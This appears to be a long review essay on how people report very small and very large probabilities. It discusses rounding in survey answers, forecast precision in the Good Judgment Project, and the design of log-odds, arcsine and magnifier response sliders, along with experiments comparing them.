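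In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea argues that the pattern still appears in the smaller group's mean, and that the median is a poor summary of these data.

The mean and median can easily disagree. Suppose 80% of people correctly value the mirror at 2.50 dollars and the rest pick an amount at random between 0 and 25. The median is 2.50 dollars, but the mean is 4.50, because there is more room for errors above the correct value than below it. If the correct value is instead 22.50, or 90% of 25 dollars, the same mixture gives a mean of 20.50. A confused minority can therefore produce an apparent weighting curve that most people don't have. Oprea's mean is weak evidence that people generally treat sure amounts like gambles, although it shows how easily mistakes can look like a preference for certainty.

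### Feelings about the outcome

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the weighting curve depends on emotion. Any chance of something exciting or frightening triggers hope or fear, and the feeling changes little as the chance grows. The curve should then be steeper at the ends and flatter in the middle for emotional outcomes than for money. In one comparison, people preferred 50 dollars to a kiss from a favourite film star when they could have either for certain, but preferred the kiss when they had a small chance of getting either.

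The comparison did not replicate when Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated it across many laboratories in *Many Labs 2*. They found a small difference in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, 95% CI −0.13 to −0.03). The replication atlas run by the research network FORRT lists no other attempt in its entry for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*.

Research on other outcomes gives the idea some support. In *Money does not stink*, people took gambles with real outcomes, in which they could lose money or have to smell an unpleasant odour. The researchers matched each monetary loss to what the person would pay to avoid the smell. People were less sensitive to probability when the outcome was an odour. This fits a flatter middle, but the finding covers only one kind of outcome and doesn't resolve the problems with the original comparison.

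Emotion can explain why people react strongly to a slight chance even if they are no better at telling small probabilities apart. A person may be as frightened by a 0.1% chance of an electric shock as by a 1% chance, and be unable to distinguish the two. On this explanation, the probability weighting curve also depends on the outcome, so it gives no reason to use the same spacing for every question on a survey.

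### What a stretched scale would do

The explanations lead to different predictions about a response scale with more room near 0 and 1.

| Explanation | Better discrimination near the ends? | Likely effect of more room there |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity | Only if it applies to perception as well as value | Finer answers if it does, no new information if it doesn't |
| Log-odds coding | Yes, within a person's range | Finer answers up to the limit of that range |
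| Recalled cases | Yes in percentage points, no in log odds | Finer answers with a modest stretch, more visible noise with a large one |
| Doubt | Not necessarily | Answers may follow the middle of the scale |
| Boundaries | Not necessarily | Any new boundary may push answers away from it |
| Complexity | No | Answers shrink more if the scale is harder to read |
| Feelings | No | No new distinctions |

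Log-odds coding and recalled cases directly support a scale that is finer near 0 and 1, because they let people make distinctions there that an evenly spaced slider could lose. Diminishing sensitivity supports such a scale only if it affects how people perceive probabilities. If people merely react more strongly to certainty, an evenly spaced slider loses none of what they know.

Doubt and boundaries could make a new scale change people's answers. On a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, the middle of the line is 1%. An unsure person who settles near the middle would answer about 1%, whereas one who falls back on the number 50% would answer the same as before. A magnifier that enlarges the stretch from 0 to 1% creates a visible boundary at 1%. If this boundary works like those in Bedi and colleagues' experiments, it will push answers just below 1% down and answers just above it up, even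 though nobody's knowledge has changed.

Several of these processes may operate at once, and their importance probably depends on the task. Someone judging a proportion of dots may have sharper perception near the ends, while someone offered a sure prize may like certainty itself. The evidence for sharper perception is strongest when people can see the proportion, and weakest for the one-off events that forecasters and risk analysts ask about. For those events, how well people can tell small probabilities apart depends at least as much on how many relevant cases they know as on how the mind codes numbers.

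## How finely people report probabilities near 0 and 1

An evenly spaced scale can lose a distinction only if people would otherwise have made it. One way to look for such distinctions is to let people give any whole percentage and see which numbers they choose. Interviewers for the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, have asked for percentages in this way since 2002. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, analysed the answers up to 2014. Here is how people responded to four of the questions:

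| Event | 0 or 100 | 50 | 25 or 75 | Other multiples of 10 | Other multiples of 5 | Any other number | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living to 75 or beyond | 20.4% | 21.9% | 8.2% | 39.0% | 5.2% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Mutual funds rising over the next year | 9.3% | 24.7% | 7.6% | 37.8% | 3.9% | 0.9% | 15.7% |
| Moving to a nursing home | 42.6% | 12.0% | 3.9% | 26.8% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
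| Paying over $8,000 in medical bills next year | 26.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% | 41.9% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 0.9% |

People could give more precise answers than multiples of 5, but few did. In each round of the survey, which had between 22 and 38 questions, only 13% to 18% of people gave even one answer that wasn't a multiple of 5.

Nearly all the answers that weren't multiples of 5 were close to 0% or 100%. For the medical bills, almost all of them were below 25% or above 75%. Between 26% and 74%, they never made up more than 0.2% of the answers to any question.

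People seem to choose finer numbers towards the ends of the scale. The mutual fund question helps to rule out the possibility that they just held more extreme beliefs than moderate ones. About as many people gave an answer in the outer parts of the scale as in the middle (leaving aside 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100), but 15% of the outer answers were not multiples of 10, compared with 7% of the middle ones.

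The heaps of answers at 0 and 100 are harder to interpret. Someone who says 0 may think the event is impossible, or may mean 0.3% and have no way to say so in whole numbers. The survey therefore can't show whether people distinguish between probabilities below 1%.

### Fifty as "no idea"

Many people who give an event a 50% chance mean that they have no idea how likely it is. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found an odd "blip" of answers at 50% in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They concluded that some people were using the number for the phrase "fifty-fifty", to mean that they didn't know. The blip vanished when the researchers offered a scale with explicit options.

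A few such answers can badly distort an average. If 90% of people think a risk is 3% and the other 10% say 50% because they don't know, the average is 7.7%. A researcher might conclude that the public exaggerates the risk, even though most people put it at 3%.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, checked this reading by asking 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asking whether each number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50 than after other numbers. Numbers followed by "don't know" were also less closely related to age, illness and visits to specialists, all of which should affect a person's chances. Comparing the numbers with facts about the people who gave them is more informative than looking at the heap at 50 alone.

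Other round numbers, such as 50%, can be just as uninformative. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, studied a survey that first asked for the lowest and highest values a 1,000-dollar investment might have in a year, and then for the chance that it would be worth more than various amounts. Someone who expects between 600 and 1,100 dollars should be nearly certain that it will be worth more than 500, so an answer of 50% contradicts the range they gave.

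On this test, at least 65% of the answers of 50% carried no information. But these made up at most 70% of all the uninformative answers, and the rest were mostly other multiples of 5 and 10. So an answer of 10% may reflect a real belief, rounded, or no belief at all.

### Different rounding in different parts of the scale

A single answer of 30% isn't enough to show how much a person rounds. Giustinelli and her co-authors had over 100 answers per person on average, so they could infer each person's rounding rule from the pattern of their answers. They inferred separate rules for health, personal finances and the economy, and within each topic for the tails of the scale (0–24% and 76–100%) and the centre (25–75%).

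Suppose someone answers four questions about money with 5%, 30%, 60% and 85%. The tail answers, 5% and 85%, are multiples of 5 but not of 10, so the researchers infer that this person rounds to the nearest 5 or finer in the tails. The centre answers, 30% and 60%, are multiples of 10, so they infer rounding to the nearest 10 or finer in the centre. They then replace each answer with a range, so 5% becomes 2.5% to 7.5% and 30% becomes 25% to 35%. They normally require two answers at a given level of fineness, but one is enough if the person gave a similarly fine answer on another topic.

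| Topic | Finer in the tails | Finer in the tails, with single-point steps there | Same in both | Coarser in the tails | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 45% | 10% | 33% | 7% | 15% |
| Personal finances | 61% | 22% | 28% | 3% | 8% |
| The economy | 40% | 9% | 39% | 6% | 15% |

The third column gives percentages of everyone, and the people in it are also counted in the second column. Most people who gave finer answers in the tails than in the centre still used steps of 5 or 10 in the tails. Between 11% and 14% of people used multiples of 10 in the tails and nothing finer than 25, 50 and 75 in the centre. They count as finer in the tails but would have little use for a scale that separates 1% from 2%.

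The method may also exaggerate the difference. A person might depart from multiples of 10 once in every 20 answers, wherever the answer falls. With 40 answers in the tails and 10 in the centre, this person will probably have at least two fine answers in the tails and fewer than two in the centre, so their answers will look finer in the tails by chance. This may be one reason the share is highest for personal finances, where people answered the most questions and often gave extreme answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual fund answers show the pattern without it.

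People's rounding habits were fairly stable. From one survey wave to the next, about 80% stayed in the same rounding category or moved to a neighbouring one. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less across the whole scale. They may have known more about the events or just been more comfortable with numbers.

Giustinelli and colleagues say that researchers can't tell from the answers why people round. One person may think a risk is 3% but say 5% to keep things simple. Another may say 5% because anything from 1% to 10% seems plausible. A finer scale could help the first person but not the second, who has no more precise estimate to report.

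### Rounding forecasts and scoring them again

Researchers can test whether precise numbers contain information by rounding them and checking whether they become less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, did this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers, who answered 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The volunteers rounded much less than the survey respondents did, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of 10, and another 25% were multiples of 5.

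The researchers divided the scale into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With seven equal bins, the lowest runs from 0 to about 14%, so a forecast of 1% becomes about 7%. They scored the original and rounded forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. For each question, they then calculated the percentage by which rounding worsened the average score.

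The next table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the people the project selected each year as its top 2%.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bins, narrower at the ends | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236% (55%) |
| Two equal bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562% (142%) |

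The largest figures make the effect of rounding look bigger than it is. If superforecasters give an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, their score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to about 0.005, a 50-fold increase, but that is still excellent. A few easy questions like this can dominate the mean, so the medians are a better guide.

The first two rows are the most useful for designing a scale. Both have seven bins, but in the first row, which follows official guidelines for US intelligence analysts, the end bins cover only about five percentage points each. Moving the boundaries towards the ends cut the superforecasters' median loss from 10.2% to 1.7% without adding any bins. However, the guidelines make room for the narrow end bins by widening others, and Friedman and his co-authors note that a majority of forecasts became less accurate than with equal bins,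 even though the average loss fell.

### Where the losses came from

Friedman and his co-authors also calculated the loss from using seven equal bins separately for each part of the scale. The figures for high probabilities mirror those for low ones, since a 5% chance that something happens is a 95% chance that it doesn't.

| Original forecast | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 3.4% (−0.5%) | 85.8% (32.2%) |
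| 15–28% | 4.3% (3.7%) | 16.2% (12.1%) |
| 29–42% | 2.3% (2.2%) | 7.0% (4.1%) |
| 43–56% | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.8% (1.0%) |

For forecasters as a whole, the accuracy lost by rounding did not come mainly from extreme forecasts. At the median, rounding those forecasts made them slightly more accurate. The improvement was 7.5% under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Many of these forecasters were probably overconfident, and rounding moved their forecasts away from 0 and 100%.

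The superforecasters lost the most accuracy near 0 and 1 when their forecasts were made less precise. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that Friedman similarly said precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events. But expressing the loss as a percentage makes the ends of the scale look more important than the middle. A forecast that is seven percentage points too high adds about 0.005 to the expected Brier score whether the true chance is 1% or 50%. That increase is about 50% of the original score when the true chance is 1%, but about 2% when it is 50%.

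Rounding can make forecasts less accurate even when the forecaster can't make fine distinctions. If a forecaster says 1% or 3% at random about events that each have a 2% chance of happening, rounding these forecasts to 7%, the midpoint of their bin, makes them less accurate, but only because 7% is too high for the whole group. A better test replaces each forecast with the average forecast in its bin. Friedman and colleagues tried this too and report that their findings held, which makes it more likely that the superforecasters could make useful distinctions within a bin.

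For each person, the researchers looked for the smallest number of equal bins at which rounding caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. This is probably an underestimate because, as *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* also notes, a small loss can be real and still escape detection. Equal bins may also hide finer knowledge near the ends of the scale. Even so, 11 bins is far fewer than the 101 answers available on a scale of whole percentages.

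The results are a good reason not to give skilled forecasters a scale with only a few broad categories. They don't show that an ordinary percentage slider is too coarse, because Friedman and his co-authors compared whole percentages only with wider bins, not with steps smaller than one percentage point. The forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. People judging the risk of a rare disaster over several decades may be much less able to make such fine distinctions.

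### Fine numbers and accurate numbers

A person can write 2% instead of 5% out of habit. Collins's *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* summarises the book's claim that people who forecast in single percentage points are more accurate than those who use multiples of 5, who are more accurate than those who use multiples of 10. But this compares different people, and better forecasters may simply prefer finer numbers. When Friedman and his co-authors took overall accuracy into account, people who used fewer multiples of 10 did not lose more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. Practice and training were better predictors of that loss. An hour of randomly assigned training in probabilistic reasoning was associated with about 0.7 more usable bins.

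In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analyses more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and finds them "overwhelmingly overconfident". Statements that the officials thought had a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

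Fine distinctions between probabilities can be informative even when the person reporting them is overconfident. Suppose the events someone calls 1% happen 8% of the time, and the events they call 5% happen 15% of the time. The numbers are wrong, but the person can still tell the two groups apart, and a scale that merged them would lose that information. If both groups happened 8% of the time, the distinction between 1% and 5% wouldn't help predict which events were more likely.

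Researchers can sometimes check whether people's answers reflect knowledge without waiting to see what happens. In *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries*, a study of survey data from India, 22% of respondents gave answers implying that they were more likely to survive ten years than five, which is impossible. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, many people in the UK greatly overestimated the chance of death for an infected person with no risk factors, putting it at around 5% to 20%. Extra space between 0 and 1% on the scale would have made little difference to them.

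The most direct evidence that fine distinctions reflect knowledge would be a record showing that events people call 5% happen more often than events they call 2%. If the true rates match those numbers, a researcher needs about 600 independent events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 50% and 53% would take over 4,000 in each group, so a gap of the same size is easier to verify near 0 or 1. But telling 0.1% from 0.2% would take more than 20,000 in each group. Friedman and his co-authors had only 380 questions to analyse, and collecting many forecasts on each question can't make up for a shortage of events. A hospital or an insurer may have enough cases to test such small differences, but there are too few wars to test them in forecasts of war.

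## How a response scale divides its length

People's knowledge and the response scale both limit how finely they can report a probability. On an evenly spaced slider 600 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 0.17 percentage points, so risks of 0.1% and 0.2% are less than a pixel apart. A designer can spread them out at that width only by squeezing other probabilities together.

A function g describes the spacing by mapping each probability p to a position on the line, from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. The slope of g at p is the slider's resolution there. On a 600-pixel slider, a slope of 1 gives each percentage point 6 pixels, and a slope of 2 gives it 12. Like the weighting function, g has an average slope of 1.

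### Five designs

| Design | Position g(p) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Even | p | 1 |
| Log odds, cut off at 0.1% and 99.9% | ½ + ln[p/(1 − p)] / 13.81 | 1 / [13.81 × p(1 − p)] |
| Arcsine | (2/π) × arcsin(√p) | 1 / [π × √(p(1 − p))] |
| Decision weight | w(p), from the 1992 formula for gains | Slope of w(p) |
| Magnifier | First quarter of the line for 0 to 1%, the rest even | 0.76 above 1% |

The log-odds slider needs cut-offs because 0% and 100% are infinitely far away in log odds. With cut-offs at 0.1% and 99.9%, for example, the line is 13.81 natural log-odds units long. Someone who means "impossible" or "certain" needs a separate button, unless the ends of the line stand for those answers. The arcsine slider also stretches the ends, but it reaches 0% and 100% without a cut-off.

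Published magnifier scales use logarithmic spacing inside the magnifying glass. In the example here, the enlarged section is 150 pixels long and runs from 0.01% to 1%, so each tenfold increase takes up 75 pixels. The other 99 percentage points occupy 450 pixels.

This is how many pixels each design gives to five stretches of probability:

| Stretch | Even | Log odds | Arcsine | Decision weight | Magnifier |
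|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.6 | 30.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 22.6 |
| 1% to 2% | 6 | 30.5 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% to 51% | 6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 98% to 99% | 6 | 30.5 | 15.9 | 24.3 | 4.5 |
| 25% to 75% | 300 | 95 | 200 | 167 | 227 |

Compared with an even slider, the log-odds slider gives five times as much room to the step from 1% to 2% and less than a third as much to the middle half of the scale. The arcsine slider also gives more room to the ends and less to the middle, but the differences are smaller.

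The magnifier helps only below 1%. Between 1% and 2% it is coarser than an even slider. The resolution drops abruptly at 1%, which is awkward for a person whose estimate is about that. The step from 0.9% to 1% gets 3.4 pixels, but the step from 1% to 1.1% gets less than half a pixel.

### The cut-off on a log-odds slider

Nothing in the mathematics of log odds says where the slider should stop, and moving the cut-off changes every other figure.

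| Cut-offs | 1% to 2% | 50% to 51% | 25% to 75% | Share of the line below 1% or above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% | 45.9 | 2.6 | 143 | None |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 30.5 | 1.7 | 95 | One third |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 22.9 | 1.3 | 72 | One half |
| One in a million at each end | 15.3 | 0.9 | 48 | Two thirds |

With cut-offs of one in a million, the log-odds slider gives the step from 1% to 2% slightly less space than the arcsine slider does, and the step from 50% to 51% takes up less than a pixel. Most of the line covers probabilities that few people can judge. A designer who wants a log-odds slider should therefore first decide the smallest probability worth recording.

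Logarithmic and log-odds scales both stretch the bottom, but only a log-odds scale also stretches the top. *Risk language and dialects*, a medical paper on communicating risk, supports a logarithmic scale by pointing out that scientists already measure earthquakes, loudness and acidity on such scales. But probability stops at 1, and a logarithmic scale leaves almost no room near that limit. On a 600-pixel line from 0.01% to 100%, the step from 1% to 2% gets 45 pixels and the step from 98% to 99% gets 0.7. Such a scale suits a question about rare side effects, but not one about whether a bridge is safe. The paper adds that researchers need to test whether its proposed scales help people.

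### Why decision weights make an odd slider

A slider spaced by w(p) to apply the certainty effect treats its two ends differently, because the 1992 curve gives more weight to the last few percentage points than to the first few. The step from 98% to 99% gets more than 1.5 times as much room as the step from 1% to 2%. The middle of the line stands for about 65%, and 50% is well to the left of it.

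A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of rain also thinks there is a 95% chance that it will stay dry. On the w(p) slider, the first answer is 79 pixels from the left end and the second is 124 pixels from the right end, so the slider would record the same belief more or less finely depending on how the question is worded. This asymmetry may make sense for a prize, since a 95% chance of winning is a different gamble from a 5% chance, but it doesn't make sense for a belief.

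The spacing would also depend on which formula the designer picked. The last five percentage points take up 124 pixels under the 1992 formula and 81 under Prelec's. The 1992 formula has a different exponent for losses, so a question about a loss would need a slider with different spacing.

### Exploiting sensitivity and correcting answers

A designer might stretch part of a slider for two reasons. One is to give people more room where they can tell close values apart. The other is to correct a distortion, such as a tendency to overstate rare events.

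How much room people can use depends on how much their estimates vary. If a person's repeated estimates of a probability p have a standard deviation of σ(p), the marks on the slider have a spread of about g′(p) × σ(p), where g′ is the slope. To make the spread the same everywhere, the designer needs:

g′(p) = c / σ(p)

Here c is the constant that makes the line the right length. For the nurse who estimates a risk by recalling independent cases, σ(p) is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which gives the arcsine slider. For someone with constant noise in log odds, σ(p) is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which gives the log-odds slider.

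An equal spread is useful because people don't always place a mark exactly where they intend. If a person's judgments have noise of 0.2 in log odds, their marks on an even slider vary by about 30 pixels near 50%, where a slip of 5 pixels hardly matters. Near 1% the marks vary by only 1.2 pixels, so the same slip is much larger than the variation in the person's judgment. On the log-odds slider, the marks vary by about 9 pixels everywhere.

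The wrong curve can stretch the end of a slider so much that it mostly displays noise. If the nurse recalls 100 patients, the marks vary by 19 pixels everywhere on the arcsine slider, but on the log-odds slider they vary by 9 pixels near 50% and 44 near 1%.

To correct a distortion, a designer needs to know people's average answer, however widely their answers vary. The spectator at the ten-horse race felt that a horse with a 10% chance had a 17% chance. If the spectator marks the line by feel, 17% of the way along, a slider that places 10% at that point, so that g(0.10) = 0.17, will record the correct 10%. The correcting slider therefore has the same curve as the person's own distortion. This works only if the person ignores the numbers on the slider. If the spectator reads the labels and looks for 17%, the slider will record 17%, however the designer spaces it.

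The two aims can call for opposite curves. Zhang and Maloney found that people sometimes exaggerate the difference between low and high frequencies instead of shrinking it. Someone who squares the odds turns a 10% chance into 1.2%. A slider that corrects this would put 10% only 7 pixels from the left end, compared with 60 on an even slider. But if this person's noise is constant in log odds, a slider that exploits their sensitivity would put 10% about 205 pixels from the left end.

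Two corrections at the same end of the scale can be meant to move answers in opposite directions. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) wanted to separate people who feel invulnerable from people who round a small risk down to 0. They asked for the chances of catching swine flu, and of dying from it if infected, on an even line from 0 to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% then got a second question with more options in that range. If rounding is the problem, some of the zeros should rise on the second question. According to Gurmankin and colleagues, the magnifier scale was meant to lower inflated answers about unlikely health events. A designer who wants better answers at the low end therefore has to decide which of these errors respondents are making.

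One can also leave the slider unchanged and adjust the answers later. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) discusses a widely used formula for this, which is a straight line in log odds.

### Uneven scales in use

The clearest examples come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens. A price of 7 cents implies a chance of about 7%. In April 2026, Kalshi's *Fixed-Point Migration*, a page for programmers who connect to the exchange, listed a price grid with steps of 0.1 cents below 10 cents and above 90, and steps of 1 cent in between. Of these 280 steps, 200 are in the top and bottom tenths of the scale.

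By November 2026, Kalshi was also using a grid with steps of 0.01 cents below 1 cent and above 99 cents, and 0.1 cents elsewhere. It applies this grid to contracts that combine several events, because the combined probability can easily be tiny. For example, five independent events that each have a 30% chance will all happen only 0.24% of the time. Polymarket's *Market Channel* documents a different approach, in which a market's price step changes when the price nears the limits, for example from 1 cent to 0.1 cents.

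Kalshi's stated reason is that small price differences near the limits are "large relative changes in implied probability". Going from 1 cent to 2 doubles the price, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by 2%. When the price rises from 98 cents to 99, the price for the trader on the other side halves, from 2 cents to 1. This argument is about money, not about how well traders can tell small probabilities apart.

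These grids also add possible answers without adding length, because traders type their prices. A market can allow prices like 0.4 cents at the ends without removing any steps from the middle, while a slider of fixed length has to take space from the middle to fit more steps at the ends.

The *FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus tells forecasters to move a slider to the probability they believe in, and mentions that some events, such as the timing of eclipses, can be predicted with a resolution like 99.9%. On an evenly spaced slider 600 pixels wide, 99.9% is 0.6 pixels from the end.

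An uneven slider is easy to build. Observable's *Non-Linear Sliders*, a code notebook from 2022, converts the position x of an ordinary browser slider to 10^x and displays the result as a percentage. Its default range is 10% to 1,000% because it is designed for multiplying quantities, not for probabilities. To make a log-odds slider, a programmer could replace 10^x with 1/(1 + e^−x) and let x run from −6.9 to 6.9.

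### Labels and tick marks

On an even slider, people can find 75% without marks by going three quarters of the way along. That position stands for 97% on the log-odds slider in the table and 85% on the arcsine slider. A respondent who assumes even spacing will therefore record a different probability from the one they meant, and the error is largest on the sliders that stretch the ends most.

Labels can prevent this, but they can also make answers cluster. Matejka, Glueck and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Visual Appearance on the Performance of Continuous Sliders*, had people rate the darkness of 50 shades of grey on a 600-pixel slider. The shades were evenly spread, so the answers should have been too. With five tick marks, the middle of the line got more than 5.5 times its expected share of answers, even though the handle didn't snap to the marks. Making the ticks thinner or shorter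 didn't help. With 21 ticks, the middle still got 2.2 times its expected share. Number labels without ticks produced broader and somewhat smaller clusters of answers.

If respondents are drawn to marks at 1%, 2% and 5% in the same way, they will leave some of the extra room between those marks unused. Shaded bands may work better than ticks. When Matejka and colleagues replaced the ticks with alternating light and dark grey bands, the heaps of responses nearly disappeared, except for a small one in the middle, and a second group of 80 people gave similar results. Outlined bands without shading produced as much heaping as ticks. All the bands were equally wide, though, unlike those on a log-odds slider marked at round numbers.

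Unlabelled ticks cause another kind of error. In a second experiment, people had to find a given percentage on the line, and some missed by exactly one tick (10 percentage points), apparently because they miscounted. On a scale with ticks at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, missing by one tick would change the answer tenfold.

On the log-odds slider, 40%, 50% and 60% are less than 18 pixels apart, so labels of ordinary size would overlap.

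Even clear labels may not make people comfortable with uneven spacing. In interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, 21 of 29 people found a logarithmic risk scale confusing or unfair, and one objected that "Spatially it's not right!" They were looking at a risk someone else had calculated, and might object less to a scale with a handle they could move. But training doesn't remove the difficulty. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales.

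A simpler solution is an even scale that stops early, such as a slider from 0 to 30%, which would have 20 pixels for each percentage point. It suits questions whose answers are almost certain to be low, but a respondent who believes 40% could not give that answer. Most of the COVID-19 interviewees who discussed this kind of scale accepted it as long as it was obvious that the scale had been cut short.

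### Readouts and typed answers

Showing a number that changes as the handle moves solves most of the reading problem, because respondents no longer have to work out the spacing. Matejka and colleagues found that this readout made people more precise than any arrangement of ticks or labels, but it was also one of the slowest designs. It also led people to favor round numbers such as 10%, 50% and 75%. In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) surveyed students at the University of Trento and also found more rounded answers with numeric feedback.

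The readout on an uneven slider should show more decimals near the ends than in the middle. Moving the log-odds slider by one pixel changes the answer by about 0.02 percentage points near 1% and 0.6 near 50%. Whole percentages would hide the small steps near the ends, while two decimals throughout would show "50.58%" to someone trying to answer 50%.

Typing the number avoids the problem of spacing, because 0.03% takes no more manual precision to enter than 60%, provided the box accepts decimals. But people often round out of habit. DeSoto's *Computerized methods for collecting confidence ratings* describes a memory experiment with 96 people in which those who typed their confidence from 0 to 100 often chose multiples of 5.

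### Where the handle starts

In the Trento surveys, the initial position of the handle also affected the answers. Stanford's business school reports an experiment in which people who dragged a slider chose answers closer to the starting point than people who clicked buttons.

*Where Should I Start?* mentions that a designer might put the handle at the midpoint, assuming this is unbiased. That assumption is harder to defend on an uneven slider. The midpoint is 50% on the log-odds and arcsine sliders, but 65% on the w(p) slider and 34% on the magnifier in the example above.

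A slider with a visible handle can also record answers that respondents did not choose. SmartSurvey's *Slider Scale*, a help page for a survey tool, warns that the slider submits its position even if the respondent never touches it. A handle that starts at 50% could therefore add to the many 50% answers from people who have no idea. One remedy is to hide the handle until the respondent clicks on the line. *Slider versus Likert scales*, a smartphone study of moods and emotions, used sliders with no starting position, no ticks and no display of the chosen number. This design is reasonable for rating a mood, but a person who wants to report a 1% risk needs to see the number.

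### Slips, small screens and the cost in the middle

The margin of 2.5 percentage points that *Touching beliefs* allows for slips of the finger is 15 pixels on an even 600-pixel slider. The effect of a 15-pixel slip to the right depends on the spacing:

| Intended answer | Even | Arcsine | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 58.5% |

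On a phone, the slider might be only 300 pixels wide, and the same slip on a log-odds slider would turn 1% into 2%, and 50% into 67%. Turning the slider upright makes it longer. Funke, Reips and Thomas (2011) suggest that vertical scales may be especially interesting for mobile surveys, because an upright screen may not show a whole horizontal scale without scrolling, and people prefer options they can see immediately.

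The log-odds slider's reduced space in the middle matters most for questions such as who will win a close election. The difference between a 55% and a 60% chance takes up 30 pixels on an even slider but 9 on the log-odds slider, where an ordinary slip can erase it. The follow-up question that Bruine de Bruin and colleagues used avoids this problem because everyone first answers on an even line, and only people who answer between 0 and 1% have to answer again.

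## Experiments comparing response scales

The argument for a finer scale depends on the premise that more room near 0 and 1 recovers lost distinctions without shifting people's answers. Researchers have tested this mostly with small probabilities, so there is much less evidence about stretching the top of a scale than the bottom.

### The magnifier and ordinary scales

In *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance*, Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2000) tested the magnifier on 100 veterans and family members and 107 university faculty and students. Each person judged the chances of six events on four response scales: the magnifier, which has a logarithmic section for 0 to 1%; a line labelled with words; a line labelled with numbers; and the phrase "1 in x", where people supplied x. Everyone answered again about two weeks later.

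The researchers also asked people to rank the six events by likelihood and compared these rankings with the order of their answers on each scale. The correlation was 0.72 for the magnifier. People's first and second answers on the magnifier had a correlation of 0.55, so the first answers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the second. Both lines did about as well as the magnifier, and "1 in x" did worse on every measure.

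The magnifier and the linear scale differed in their smallest answers. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on the linear scale and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier. The United States had about 4 million births a year at the time, so a rate of 1 in 100 would have meant 40,000 sets of sextuplets a year. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would have meant 40, which is still too many but far closer to the true number. Answers about likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, were the same with and without the magnifier.

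The rankings don't measure whether the answers are the right size, because dividing every answer by 1,000 would leave the order and the correlation unchanged. Even a coarse scale also lets people rank catching a cold above having sextuplets. Six events with chances between 0.01% and 1% would have been a harder test and would have left more room for the magnifier to improve the rankings.

The "1 in x" scale may have performed poorly because whole-number values of x allow no answer between 1 in 2 (50%) and 1 in 1 (100%). Someone with an 80% chance of catching a cold would have to write "1 in 1.25". People also have to remember that a larger x means a smaller chance. Both problems are less serious for very rare events, where nobody needs an answer above 50%.

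### Lower answers for common risks

Gurmankin and colleagues found that the magnifier can lower answers outside the range it enlarges. They randomly gave 463 undergraduates either the magnifier or a standard rating scale, and told some of them the actual size of the risks. Among students who weren't told, those using the magnifier gave lower answers for events with chances both below and above 1%. The scale made no difference among students who were told the actual risks.

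Gurmankin and colleagues found the same drop for risks above 1% in a second experiment with 105 undergraduates, and again with 222 hypertension patients at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia, who judged their own chances of a heart attack or stroke. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use the magnifier for risks above 1%.

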